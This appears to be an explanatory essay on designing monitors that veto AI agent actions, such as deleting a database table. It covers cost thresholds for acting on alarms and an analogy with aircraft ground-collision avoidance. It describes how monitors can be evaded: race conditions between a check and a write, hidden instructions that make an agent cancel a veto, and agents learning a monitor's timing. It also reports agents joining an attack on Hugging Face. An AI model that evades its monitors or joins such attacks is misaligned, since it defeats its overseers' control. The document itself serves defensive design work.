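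The monitor can let the agent copy addresses and correct its own mistakes. Before the agent deletes the old table, the monitor can check that somebody has successfully restored a recent backup, the two tables match, no program is still reading the old one, and a human has approved deleting this particular table.

These conditions can change after they are checked. Zheng and colleagues tested a check that ran just before a separate write. When another program made a harmful change in between, the check did no better than having no check. Putting the check inside the write command helped with conditions on a single record, but not always with conditions that involved other tables. In one test, another program was adding a reference to a file just as the agent deleted the file, and the check missed the new reference in all 100 trials. Making both programs wait for the same lock prevented every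 unsafe deletion.

The right response to an alarm depends on the step. Suppose a false stop costs $20, because a database administrator has to spend ten minutes on it. A bad batch costs $40 to copy again, and a wrong deletion costs $50,000. The thresholds are:

- Copying a batch: 20 / (40 + 20) ≈ 33%
- Deleting the old table: 20 / (50,000 + 20) ≈ 0.04%

An alarm that is right 2% of the time is well worth acting on before the deletion, but not during the copying. The administrator should check every deletion, even without an alarm, if more than one such deletion in 2,500 would go wrong and the administrator would notice the problem when checking. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even when auto mode is on.

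If the monitor breaks, the copying can continue because the old table still holds every address, but the deletion has to wait. Checking 40 shops would take one administrator nearly seven hours, so the company shouldn't schedule all the deletions for the same evening. The administrator should receive the reason for each block and be able to lift it. Before the agent works on a real shop, the company should run the migration on copies with and without the monitor and compare how many migrations finish correctly.

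### Where the aircraft analogy breaks

Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because the terrain doesn't react to it and the pilot also wants to avoid a crash. An AI agent may be following instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page, or it may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see such misalignment in practice and attributed its own incidents to overeager agents. A monitor still has to allow for both possibilities, because nobody can rule them out from the agent's behaviour so far.

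The human responsible for an agent's work should be able to override the monitor, but the agent should not. An F-16 pilot can cancel an automatic recovery because the pilot often knows more than the computer and will probably die if the decision is wrong. An agent doesn't bear the consequences in that way, and a hidden instruction that makes it delete a database could also make it cancel the veto. The agent can object and offer evidence, but somebody has to check that evidence independently.

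The responsible human isn't always the user. If the user is trying to build a weapon, the power to lift the veto has to stay with the developer or an organisation that has vetted the user.

An agent can also adapt to the monitor's timing. The F-16 can wait until 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment because mountains don't adapt to its timing, but an agent that receives a notice after every block may learn which actions get through. A monitor facing a possible adversary may therefore have to act earlier, and accept more false alarms, than one that guards only against mistakes.

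Finally, Auto GCAS can calculate the time available from the laws of motion. Nobody has an equation for how many more steps an agent can take before the damage becomes irreversible, so a developer has to estimate that number from experiments and leave a larger margin.

The analogy still partly holds, because pilots can be misled too. A disoriented pilot may be sure the aircraft is level when it is diving, and the F-16's designers blocked some of the pilot's controls during a recovery.

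### When many false stops are worthwhile

The cost rule supports very strict vetoes when the possible harm is vast. Suppose a false stop costs $1,000 and a correct one prevents $10 billion of damage. Stopping is then worthwhile if the probability of that damage is above about one in 10 million, even if almost every alarm is false.

There is also a case for leaning towards caution when the estimates are poor, because a company that overestimates the danger wastes some work but can relax the monitor later, while one that underestimates it may not get a chance to correct the mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example of too little restraint in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A strict monitor does especially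 little harm in internal tests, where a false stop usually only wastes computing time and delays the results.

But a large enough B can justify almost any veto, so its value needs scrutiny. No test can distinguish a probability of one in 10 million from one in 10 billion, yet only the first would justify the stop in this example. B also includes only the harm that the stop prevents, so it may be close to zero if an attacker can get the same help from another model. And a false stop can do great harm, for example by delaying a security update for hospitals during an attack.

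People may also switch off a veto that stops them too often. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous actions but is off for 30% of the work catches 69% overall, fewer than a monitor that catches 83% and always stays on. The strictest vetoes should therefore cover a short list of actions that could do extreme harm and that people rarely need.

Anthropic's auto mode has a small-scale veto in its "hard denies". These cover actions that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. The user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand. That is reasonable for a developer's own code, but a veto meant to prevent a catastrophe would need an override that no single user controls.
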